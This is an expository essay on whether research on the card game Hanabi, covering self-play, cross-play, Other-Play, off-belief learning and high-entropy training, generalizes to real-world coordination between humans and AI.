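# Whether lessons from Hanabi generalize to real-world human-AI coordination

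## How Hanabi is played and how coordination with strangers is measured

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza published it in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, a leading prize for board games. A team does well only if its members work out what a partner means by a hint or a discard. AI researchers took up the game for that reason, and since 2019 it has been a main test of whether an AI agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met.

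Many researchers hope that whatever makes an agent a good Hanabi partner for a stranger will also help outside the game. A self-driving car, for example, shares the road with drivers who had no part in its training, and a household robot works around people it has never seen. Others suspect that Hanabi is too odd for researchers to learn much from it about such cases.

### The rules for two players

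The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing away, so only the partner sees them. On each turn, a player must give a hint, discard a card or play a card.

To give a hint, a player uses one of the team's eight shared tokens, names one colour or one rank, and points to the matching cards in the partner's hand. Bauza's rulebook, *Hanabi*, requires a player who mentions green to point out every green card. Hints are therefore always true, and a colour hint can never single out one of three green cards. Discarding removes a card from the game and returns a token to the team. A played card goes on its stack if it is the next one in order. Otherwise, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.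 Completing a stack also returns a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has had one last turn. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. Papers differ on how to score a team that runs out of lives. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as an AI benchmark, gives such a team zero. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) lets the team keep its points in tests of agents with people. A team that runs out of lives after 14 successful plays therefore scores 0 under one rule and 14 under the other. This difference affects comparisons of scores with strangers, because those teams often run out of lives.

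Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, counting the eight it starts with, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. The team wants to play 25 cards, and fully identifying a card takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank. A single hint can mark several cards, but 29 hints are still too few, so players have to convey more with a hint than its literal content.

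### How a hint carries extra meaning

Ann and Ben are playing a two-player game. The red 1 and red 2 are on the table, no other stack has got past 1, and Ben has just drawn the red 3. Ann uses a token to tell Ben that his new card is a 3.

The hint's literal meaning is that this card is a 3 and Ben's other four cards are not. The deck has ten 3s, two of them red. If Ben has seen none of them, the chance that this one is red is one in five, and playing it would usually lose a life. But Ben can also ask why Ann chose to hint at this card now, when so few tokens are left. Ann can see the card, and a green 3 would have been no use yet. So Ben plays it, and the red stack grows to 3. The example comes from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to describe an agent that signals playable cards by naming their rank.

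The choice between hinting colour and hinting rank can also carry information. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player with a playable red 1 is told "red" when the hint could have been "1". The player can infer that the red card is playable, and perhaps also that the hand contains another 1 that is not. Bard and colleagues report that beginners make the first kind of inference in their first game, and attribute this to theory of mind, the human ability to reason about what other people believe and intend.

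A convention is a shared rule for choosing or reading actions that works because partners follow it. Ben needed very little convention because he could nearly guess Ann's purpose from the table. Other conventions are completely arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left, whatever that card is. Two programs that have practised together can use this rule flawlessly, but a newcomer has no way to guess it because nothing in the rules of the game favours blue over yellow or the first card over the fourth.

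### Policies, self-play and cross-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given whatever a player has seen and done so far in a game. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each seat.

Researchers model Hanabi as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The state consists of the order of the deck, both hands, the stacks, and the remaining tokens and lives. Each player observes only part of the state and must act on their own history of observations and actions. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Every reward goes to the team as a whole. $J(A^1, A^2)$ is the average total score when agent A's policy for the first seat plays with agent A's policy for the second.

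That quantity is A's self-play score. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In training, the program plays millions of games from both seats, and reinforcement learning shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher scores. Cross-play means testing an agent with a partner it did not train with. For two agents A and B, the cross-play score is the average over both ways of seating them:

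$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,J(A^1,B^2) + J(B^1,A^2)\,\right]$$

Both seatings count because an agent may behave differently when it moves first. Here is an invented example, with the average scores of two agents in all four arrangements:

| First seat | A in second seat | B in second seat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 23 |

The cross-play score is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, and the average self-play score, from the diagonal, is 23.5. Ten agents would need a ten-by-ten table, still with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, call the difference between the two averages the self-play–cross-play gap, which is 18.5 points here. A large gap means that agents rely on habits that only their own training partners share.

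In most papers, A and B come from separate runs of the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. This is called inter-seed cross-play. It is a very mild test of coordination with strangers, because the two agents have the same designer, code and goal.

### How two good agents fail together

Agents trained by ordinary self-play often do badly even on this test. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method called SAD, using four slightly different network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when playing with one another.

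Researchers studying how agents responded to hints found that one agent, A, hinted a particular colour (say, blue) to mean "discard your first card", while its partner, B, read the same hint as "play your second card". Both conventions work when each agent plays with a copy of itself. A's copy discards a useless card, which earns back a hint token, and B's copy adds a card to a stack. But if A hints blue to B, B plays its second card, which A did not intend, and the team loses a life unless the card happens to fit. Three such mistakes end the game. If B hints blue to get a good card played, A discards its first card instead. If that card was a 5, the team can no longer complete that colour's stack, because the deck has only one 5 of each colour.

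Every hint in these games was literally true, and each agent did what had earned it points in training. Bard and colleagues had found a similar clash a year earlier. One of their agents used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show why self-play has no tendency to avoid such clashes. Two players each pick one of three actions at the same time. If both pick the first or both pick the second, they get 2. If one picks the first and the other the second, they get −2. If either picks the third, they get 1. The best self-play policies always pick the first action or always pick the second. Nothing distinguishes these two policies, so among many independently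 trained agents, about half the pairs would match and half would clash, for an average of 0. Agents that all picked the third action would get 1 with one another, but self-play training favors the first two actions because matching on either gives 2.

The drop in score when agents play with unfamiliar partners varies considerably. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a standard algorithm, and gave them only a small bonus for random behaviour. In two-player Hanabi, the agents averaged 24.51 when playing with themselves and 15.45 when playing with one another. With four players, the averages were 24.59 and 0.31. The highest possible average is slightly below 25 because some deals cannot be won.

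Self-play strongly tends to produce private conventions, but it doesn't always. Rainbow, one of the learning algorithms that Bard and colleagues tried, was an early exception. It arrived at nearly the same strategy in every run, which was to hint ranks, usually to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues guessed that Rainbow's very short memory and heavy random exploration at the start of training limited the strategies it could learn.

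### The two challenges of 2019

Bard and colleagues posed two problems. The first, self-play, is to find the joint policy with the highest average score, either within 100 million turns of training or with no limit. At the time, the best learned two-player agent averaged 23.92, and a hand-written program called SmartBot averaged 22.99. Later agents score around 24.5, which leaves little room for improvement.

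The second problem is play with unknown partners. The researcher draws teammates from a pool of players the agent has never met. Before playing, the agent may watch ten games that these teammates play among themselves, so that it can learn their conventions and adapt. It then plays a single game with them. The researcher wipes the agent's memory after each trial and runs at least 1,000 trials.

None of the agents in the paper could use the sample games, and each played a fixed policy. In the two-player game, the agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves and far less with each other, and some scored near zero with every partner except their own copy. These results show how incompatible the fixed policies were, but not how well an agent that learned from the sample games would have done.

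### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

A year later, Hu and colleagues posed a version with no sample games and named it zero-shot coordination. In this version, several AI designers can agree beforehand on a training method but cannot discuss the strategies their agents will learn. They need to choose a method that will let their agents cooperate the first time they meet. The paper's example is a set of firms whose autonomous cars have to deal with one another in new traffic situations every day.

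Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners of any origin, including people. The agent usually has some chance to learn about its partner as they interact. Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem, in which the agent's policy is fixed before the partners meet and someone else has trained the partner using the same method. Cui and colleagues defend the narrower problem by pointing out that no agent can prepare for every competent Hanabi partner. For example, a blue hint from one of the agents A and B above means "discard", while the same hint from the other means "play", so without some evidence about who is hinting, no response is right for both.

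The narrow definition assumes partners trained with the same algorithm, which human players are not. An agent could therefore meet it perfectly and still be useless to a person, a limitation that papers do not always acknowledge. Hu and colleagues justified cross-play between their own agents as an easy proxy, arguing that if separate runs of one method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with anything else, "let alone humans". But success in cross-play does not show that agents will work well with humans. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls high inter-seed cross-play necessary but not sufficient, while noting that it remains the main yardstick for comparing methods.

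Cui and colleagues found an example of this shortfall in Hanabi itself. They tested agents trained with Other-Play, a method that shuffles the colour labels during training. These agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play with one another, but only 4.05 with "Color Bot", an agent that the researchers had nudged towards hinting colours. The Other-Play agents mostly hint ranks. Either habit would make sense to a human player, so Color Bot was not an especially unusual partner.

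Chirra and colleagues also object that the standard definition of zero-shot coordination leaves out a common way for human strangers to cooperate. Experienced human players, even those who have never played together, often agree before a game to use conventions they have all read, such as the H-group conventions, a published system for online play.

Inter-seed cross-play is also a stand-in because nearly every paper runs one team's code several times, while the definition assumes separate teams writing separate code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by producing 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in programming details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped the eleven that played poorly even with themselves and paired the rest in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Agents from different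 versions averaged 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version. This suggests that the shortcut matters little for Other-Play in Yokai, but a single group wrote all the versions. A second team working only from the published description might depart from it in ways that nobody thought to vary.

### Three things that might generalize

Research on Hanabi has produced a diagnosis, a set of algorithms and a set of tests, and whether its lessons generalize is a separate question for each. The evidence in the later sections falls into these three categories.

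The diagnosis is that self-play produces private conventions, which make agents fail with strangers. It generalizes if agents trained by self-play on other tasks also do well with their own copies and badly with new partners, for the same reason. The reason matters because unfamiliar partners also cause trouble by leading an agent into situations it never met in training. Yu and colleagues paired 30 self-play agents in every combination and measured how often a new partner would have chosen the same action as the partner from training. Scores rose almost linearly with that figure, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905, as both explanations predict.

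A result from Cui and colleagues points more to the second. They trained agents at successive levels, each learning to partner the agent one level below. The top-level agents lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with the partner they had trained with, and in roughly 20% with the equivalent partner from another training run, though the second figure varied widely between runs. In more than 90% of these losses, the agent had estimated that the fatal play was good and the safe alternatives were bad. It seems to have misjudged its situation, whatever convention its partner was using. The diagnosis may therefore be incomplete even within Hanabi.

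The main algorithms for reducing reliance on private conventions are Other-Play and off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had taken them. These algorithms generalize if they also raise scores with strangers in tasks built differently from Hanabi. They could fail to do so even if private conventions cause problems in those tasks too. For example, Other-Play needs to know which labels are interchangeable, as the five colours are in Hanabi, and it would have nothing to shuffle in a task without such labels.

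The tests are inter-seed cross-play and similar measures, including games with human proxy agents, which are programs trained on records of human play. A test generalizes if the methods that do best on it also do best with real people on real tasks. A test can fail to generalize even when the algorithms work, because it can rank them in the wrong order. Researchers who use it to choose methods would then keep improving a score that no longer tracks how well those methods coordinate with people.

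## The case that Hanabi's lessons carry over

Researchers who expect Hanabi's lessons to carry over argue that the game isolates the difficulty of working out what a partner knows and what they meant by an action, which people face in almost any joint task. The players share one score, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, and they don't need quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. When two agents that each average 24 points with copies of themselves fail together, neither selfishness nor clumsiness can explain it.

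*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) models this reasoning as two nested beliefs. A player first estimates their own hand. Because the partner can see that hand and reasons from it, the player uses the estimate to infer what the partner probably believes about the partner's own cards. The paper argues that two levels of belief are enough for efficient play and resemble how people reason in the game.

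Hanabi also makes it easy to separate a fact from a convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hint that a card is green. The card is green no matter who gives the hint, and the paper calls this grounded information. If the players have agreed to name colours only for playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable. The same distinction exists outside the game. The paper by Hu and colleagues that introduced Other-Play mentions the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right. Either works if everyone does it, but a newcomer cannot deduce the local rule from first principles.

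The other half of the case concerns the algorithms. Other-Play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training are defined without reference to cards, colours or hints. They apply to Dec-POMDPs in general, though each has its own conditions. On this view, Hanabi is a convenient test for methods meant for other problems.

### Other-Play

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. For example, Hanabi stays the same game if every red card becomes blue and every blue card becomes red. Its five colours allow 120 such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. Private rules about "blue" depend on both players using the same labels, as two copies of a self-play agent always do.

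Other-Play takes the shared labels away. Before each training game, the program draws a random colour relabelling for each agent separately, so cards that look blue to one may look yellow to the other. An agent that hints "blue" to get the first card played cannot tell which colour its partner will see, and the private rule stops paying. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

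$$\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $|\Phi|$ is the number of them (120 in Hanabi), and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. The expression is the team's average score over all relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ without this averaging.

The three-action game from the previous section shows what the average does. The team's payoffs are:

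| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the game unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry. "Always pick 1" scores highest under self-play because it earns 2 when paired with a copy of itself. Other-Play swaps the partner's actions half the time, which changes the payoff to −2, so the same policy averages 0. "Always pick 3" earns 1 with or without the swap, so it scores higher under Other-Play.

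Mixing the actions does not help. Suppose each player picks one of the first two actions with probability $p$ and the third otherwise. Both avoid the third action with probability $p^2$, and random relabelling then makes them match half the time, so their average payoff is 0. In every other case they get 1. The expected payoff is $1 - p^2$, which is highest at $p = 0$, when both players always choose the third action. Other-Play thus gives up a possible payoff of 2 to guarantee 1 with any partner trained the same way.

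Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who choose among the nine identical levers match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, so the sensible choice is the tenth lever. Self-play never settles on it, because an agent training with a copy of itself scores more by matching on any other lever. Across 30 seeds, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers, while self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed completely with strangers.

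The paper also proves that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of methods gives the team a higher return. The proof assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries but share no names for the actions, so every relabelled version of a policy is equally likely to come out of training. Forkel and colleagues add that a game can have several policies that are all optimal for Other-Play but are incompatible with one another.

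Many arbitrary conventions also survive shuffling because they do not depend on labels. One of the Other-Play agents in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change that rule, since every colour carries the same message, but a newcomer would find it no easier to guess than the rule about blue.

Other-Play sharply raised cross-play scores in Hanabi, but the best result also relied on an auxiliary task. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents in each of four ways. Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding the auxiliary task instead, which trains the network to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown, raised it to 17.65. With both additions, the agents averaged 22.07 in cross-play and 24.06 in self-play.

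Papers usually quote 22.07 as the score for Other-Play, but that score also depended on an auxiliary task that exists only for Hanabi. Alone, the auxiliary task improved scores more than Other-Play did. Network size also mattered, since agents trained with SAD and Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when their networks were smallest, while agents with larger networks had more ways to differ. Other-Play, the general method, was therefore responsible for only part of the first big improvement in Hanabi.

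### Off-belief learning

Other-Play changes the labels that a partner sees. Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. It needs no list of symmetries, and training goes as follows:

1. The designer picks a reference policy, $\pi_0$. The usual choice is to act completely at random.
2. At each turn, the agent works out what it would believe about the hidden cards if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ up to that point.
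3. For each action it could take, it estimates the team's future reward under that belief, assuming that everyone follows the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on.
4. Training shifts $\pi_1$ towards the actions with the highest estimates.

The past and the future thus get different treatment. In symbols, the value of a situation is

$$V(h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(g)$$

where $h$ is everything the player has seen and done, $g$ runs over the full histories, hidden cards included, that could lie behind it, $P(g \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the belief from step 2, and $V^{\pi_1}(g)$ is the expected reward when everyone plays $\pi_1$ from there.

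A random reference policy removes conventions because random actions carry no message. A player who acts at random is as likely to hint "green" when the green card is playable as when it is useless, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

A small signalling game shows why the agent still needs to assume a sensible partner in the future. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob can't see it. Alice can switch a light on, switch it off, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or bail out, which ends the game. If she doesn't bail out, Bob either guesses the pet or bails out himself. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, a correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one −10, removing the barrier subtracts 3, and bailing out scores 1 whoever does it.

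Agents trained by self-play learn to signal with the light because using it doesn't reduce their score. In some runs "on" comes to mean cat, and in others dog. Either code earns 10 when an agent plays with a copy of itself. Two agents with opposite codes earn −10, so a large population split evenly between the codes averages 0.

Under off-belief learning with a random reference policy, Bob instead interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, so cat and dog remain equally likely. A guess is then worth 0 on average and bailing out is worth 1, so he bails out. Removing the barrier loses 3 points but lets Bob see the pet and guess correctly for 10. Alice therefore expects 1 from the light, 1 from ending the game and $10 - 3 = 7$ from removing the barrier. She removes it, and any two agents trained this way score 7 together.

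K-level reasoning, an older idea, fails here because it assumes that a partner acts randomly in the future as well as the past. If Bob picks among his three options at random, removing the barrier is worth $-3 + (10 - 10 + 1)/3$, or about −2.7, so Alice ends the game for 1. In 2021, Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with a barrier that costs 5 and ten training runs per method. Off-belief agents earned 5 with every partner from their group. First-level agents trained with k-level reasoning ended the game, and higher-level ones went straight to arbitrary light codes.

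#### Levels of reasoning

An agent that ignores everything its partner might mean gives up useful information. To recover some of it, the designer repeats the procedure with the finished policy $\pi_1$ as the new reference. This produces the level 2 policy, which becomes the reference for level 3, and so on.

Ben's newly drawn 3 from the previous section shows the difference. Only a red 3 was playable, and Ann hinted that the card was a 3. A level-1 Ben treats the hint as random, puts the chance of red at one in five and doesn't play the card. A level-2 Ben assumes that the hint came from a level-1 Ann, who tends to spend tokens on helpful facts. She would have had more reason to hint at a red 3 than a green one, so Ben raises his estimate that the card is red. This inference goes beyond the literal hint, but it is based on what a helpful partner would do, so two separately trained Bens should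 both make it.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given reference policy $\pi_0$ always leads to the same learned policy, whatever the random seed, once the designer has fixed how strongly the learned policy favours the best action. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value of the last move depends only on the rewards and on the belief, which $\pi_0$ fixes. That determines the policy at the last move, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

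The proof requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time, off-belief learning can reduce to self-play. In a one-move game that scores 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, there are no earlier moves to interpret, and separate runs can settle on different actions. The paper's remedy is to order the moves artificially and hide the earlier move from the later player. In the three-action game above, the second player would then assume the first player moved at random, expect 1/3 from each of the first two actions and 1 from the third, and pick the third. But the order can change the resulting policy, so separate designers would have to agree on the order too.

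Hanabi is too large for exact beliefs to be computed, so Hu and colleagues used two neural networks. They trained one on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's hidden hand, card by card. The other learned the policy. At each turn of a training game, the program sampled a hand from the first network, simulated the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and used the resulting rewards as the learning target. The game then continued with the real cards. The procedure needs a simulator that can start from any hypothetical position, which is easy to build for a card game but harder for most work with people.

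These are the results for two players, averaged over five training runs:

| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |

A level-1 agent, which reads nothing into its partner's behaviour, still gets nearly 21 points in Hanabi. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. For another 28% it knows only the rank, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Inferring a partner's intentions adds about three points.

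The theorem rules out a gap at any level, but in practice each level inherits small errors from the network below it, so the gap widens. Runs of the pet game also began to diverge at higher levels because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler method. Many reinforcement learning programs already give agents a bonus for randomness, which keeps them from settling on a habit too soon. The amount of randomness in a policy $\pi$ is its entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the game's rewards.

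When the bonus has a small coefficient, training can settle on many different policies, depending on the seed. Increasing the coefficient pulls every run towards random play. Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP with finitely many situations and a fixed maximum length has a finite threshold above which training can settle on only one policy, and that idealized training reaches this policy from any starting policy.

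The same theorem shows that this policy respects all of the game's symmetries, without requiring the designer to list them. Because relabelling leaves the game unchanged, the relabelled version of a resting point must also be a resting point. Only one resting point exists, so the policy and its relabelled version are identical.

In the three-action game, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Solving the theorem's equations at $\alpha = 1.2$ gives a policy that picks the third action about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. By the formula above, that policy earns only $1 - 0.56^2$, or about 0.69. The final step, after training, is to always take the most probable action. Every agent then picks the third action and earns 1.

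The theorem assumes a kind of training that no computer carries out on a large game. It gives every action in every situation its own adjustable number, whereas real agents use neural networks. It also assumes that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper claimed that training also converges with finite steps and noisy estimates of that direction. Forkel and colleagues have since found a mistake in that part of the proof, and the claim is now a conjecture.

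The form of the bonus also matters. The theorem holds when the bonus rewards the agent for being random at the current move. A popular alternative also rewards reaching situations where the agent can be random later, which can make coordination worse. Suppose scoring 2 in the three-action game unlocks a second round with ten meaningless buttons. Under the alternative, pressing the buttons at random earns a large bonus, so a larger coefficient strengthens the incentive to match on action 1 or action 2, and separate runs again choose differently.

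A more serious limit is that the one policy all runs settle on may be a poor one. Suppose removing the barrier in the pet game costs 8 instead of 3. Removing it is still the best choice for agents without a shared code, since it earns $10 - 8 = 2$ and bailing out earns 1. But runs stop inventing light codes only when the coefficient on the randomness bonus is about 8 or more. At 8.1, the bonus makes Bob so random that he guesses correctly only about 71% of the time even when he can see the pet. Showing him the pet is therefore worth about 6.7 before costs. At a cost of 3, that leaves 3.7 and Alice removes the barrier, but at a cost of 8 it leaves −1.3, so she learns to bail out. Removing the randomness afterwards doesn't help, because Alice has already learned not to rely on Bob.

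The same problem would arise wherever cooperation requires one partner to make a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the other responds almost without error. Forkel and colleagues think the card game Yokai may be such a case, since their agents there agreed only after becoming too random to play well. There is also no formula for finding the threshold in advance, and it varies with the network and other training settings. In Hanabi, networks that remembered only their latest observation needed much larger bonuses than those with a longer memory.

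Hanabi was a favourable case. Agents trained with independent PPO, the standard algorithm, had averaged 15.45 in cross-play. When Forkel and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05, the average rose to 24.45, and self-play scores fell by only 0.03 points.

### How the two-player gap closed

In five years, the difference between self-play and inter-seed cross-play in two-player Hanabi went from more than 20 points to almost nothing:

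| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with Other-Play and the auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, reimplemented by Forkel and colleagues | 24.35 | 24.30 | 0.05 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.45 | 0.03 |

The first two rows come from a harder test, because those twelve agents had four different network designs, while the agents in the later rows differed only in their random seeds. The easier test does not explain the progress after Other-Play, because when Hu and colleagues retrained Other-Play agents with a single design in 2021, the cross-play score was 21.77, slightly lower than before.

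Other researchers have also reproduced the newer scores. Chirra and colleagues downloaded the released agents and played 1,024 games per pairing. The agents from high-entropy training scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, and the original level-4 off-belief agents scored 24.12 and 23.76.

Larger teams gained even more. With the small bonus, three-player teams averaged 3.57 in cross-play, and four- and five-player teams averaged less than 1. With a larger bonus and a network that processes public and private information separately, the averages were 24.55 for three players, 24.30 for four and 23.59 for five. The five-player agents needed a bonus coefficient of 0.08.

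The method that performed best in Hanabi is also the least specific to the game, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the lessons generalize. The Other-Play agents had a list of Hanabi's symmetries and a training task written for Hanabi. Off-belief learning replaced both with a reference policy, a belief network and a simulator. High-entropy training needs only a larger value for a setting that most programs already have. It also takes less computing time. One two-player run took Forkel and colleagues more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning. If success in Hanabi depended on exploiting the game's peculiarities, the more successful methods should have been more specialized to it.

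That argument is good evidence that researchers did not overfit by building knowledge of Hanabi into the method, but a general method could still succeed because the game happens to suit it. Hanabi's threshold is low enough for agents to learn excellent play above it, and the theorem does not guarantee that this will be true of the next task.

### What the proofs cover

The claim that these methods work for any Dec-POMDP combines mathematical results with measurements, and the mathematical results have different conditions:

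| Method | What its designers proved | Where the proof applies |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | No stable pair of training methods does better for designers who share no labels | Games whose symmetries the designers know |
| Off-belief learning | The same reference policy leads to the same trained policy in every run | Games of limited length in which players take turns |
| High-entropy training | Above some coefficient, all runs reach one policy that respects every symmetry | Any finite Dec-POMDP, with exact training and no neural network |

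The results for off-belief learning and high-entropy training are mainly about agreement, which is easy to get if quality does not matter. A method that always produced completely random agents would have no gap between self-play and cross-play in any game. Off-belief learning does guarantee that each new level scores at least as well as its reference policy, apart from a small loss that shrinks as the agent becomes less random. But for level 1 with a random reference, this guarantees only that the agent is no worse than random play.

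The high scores are therefore a finding about Hanabi. No theorem implied that level 1 would get nearly 21 points, that three more levels would add another three, or that a coefficient of 0.05 would be enough. Researchers also learned only by experiment that neural networks with noisy training come close to what the exact versions of these methods would produce. The mathematics carries over to a kitchen or a road to the extent that a Dec-POMDP describes the setting and the other conditions hold, but the agents' performance there would have to be measured again.

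### From other agents to people

None of these methods uses data about people, so the case also needs a reason to expect that what works with AI partners will work with human ones. In 2021, Hu and colleagues described independent training runs as a stand-in for a person's independent reasoning. A human stranger, like an agent from another run, knows the rules and the goal but doesn't know the conventions that the first agent developed in training. An agent that works only with partners who share its conventions will fail with both.

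The argument works best for ruling methods out. In the earlier example, a blue hint meant "discard" to one agent and "play" to the other. A person who reads blue hints in one fixed way will clash with at least one of them, so a designer whose method produces both kinds of agent is relying on luck. This applies to methods that learn without human data. An agent trained on records of human play could work well with people even if the same algorithm gave incompatible results elsewhere, because the data would determine which convention it learned.

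Hu and colleagues used cross-play as a filter while developing Other-Play. They also tried k-level reasoning, the related cognitive hierarchies model, and training in a population of agents. None produced high cross-play scores, and they concluded that high cross-play is a necessary condition for playing well with people. But the filter can reject a good idea because it was implemented badly. Their k-level agents never scored above 2.48 in cross-play, while a k-level agent in the off-belief learning paper a year later averaged 17.17.

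Researchers have tested some of the steps between pairing agents from different seeds and pairing an agent with a human. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents in Yokai did about as well across different implementations as across seeds. They have not tested off-belief learning this way. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different entropy coefficients and found them almost perfectly compatible, as long as the coefficients were high and close together. Two teams that agreed on high-entropy training would not need to agree on the exact setting.

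The evidence that coordination extends to partners trained by a different method is weaker. Hu and colleagues tested off-belief agents with Color Bot, which prefers colour hints, and with Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that prefers rank hints. From level 2 to level 4, the off-belief agents' average score with Color Bot rose from 18.74 to 21.78, but their average with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Their cross-play scores with one another rose over the same levels, so better coordination within the group came with better results for only one of the two unfamiliar partners.

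Supporters of this view cite experiments in many games, which suggest that people reason only a few steps about what others think, and fewer when they expect an inexperienced partner. Self-play does not limit how many steps a convention can involve, but off-belief learning lets the designer choose the number. Its first level uses only the kind of plain information that human strangers can exchange. By level 4, the agents' decisions to play a card depended on colour and rank information in roughly the same proportions as those of a program trained on human games.

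Hu and colleagues stated a "ZSC hypothesis", that improvements in zero-shot coordination lead to better coordination with people. They considered it validated because off-belief agents also scored higher with that human-trained program than earlier agents did. In a small trial in the 2020 paper, 20 members of a board game club did better with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent.

Hu and colleagues listed human habits that their method, off-belief learning, misses. People discard in ways that a partner can easily predict, to protect against misunderstandings. They also adjust to each other and can establish a new convention in the middle of a game. An off-belief agent keeps the same policy throughout the game, however its partner responds.

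## The case that Hanabi is unrepresentative

Critics accept that agents now coordinate almost perfectly in Hanabi, but argue that the game has features that help the training methods and that most shared work lacks. The designer knows every rule, players act one at a time, the five colours are interchangeable, everyone is trying to raise the same score, and no hint is ever false. The methods depend on these features to different degrees, so removing one can badly weaken one method without affecting another.

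### Rules the designer knows in full

Off-belief learning trains an agent by simulating play from imagined positions, so it needs a simulator that can start from any position. Chirra and colleagues list this among the assumptions that limit the method. In a kitchen shared with a person, the simulator would have to start from any arrangement of pans and food. It would also have to include what the person had noticed, because the simulated play includes the person's response.

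Off-belief learning also needs more computation when turns are longer. In two-player Hanabi, it simulates two actions, the agent's and the partner's, for every action the agent learns from. In Yokai, players try to bring face-down cards of the same colour together, and each turn takes four actions. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, therefore had to simulate eight. As far as they know, theirs was the first implementation of off-belief learning outside Hanabi and toy problems, more than four years after the method was published.

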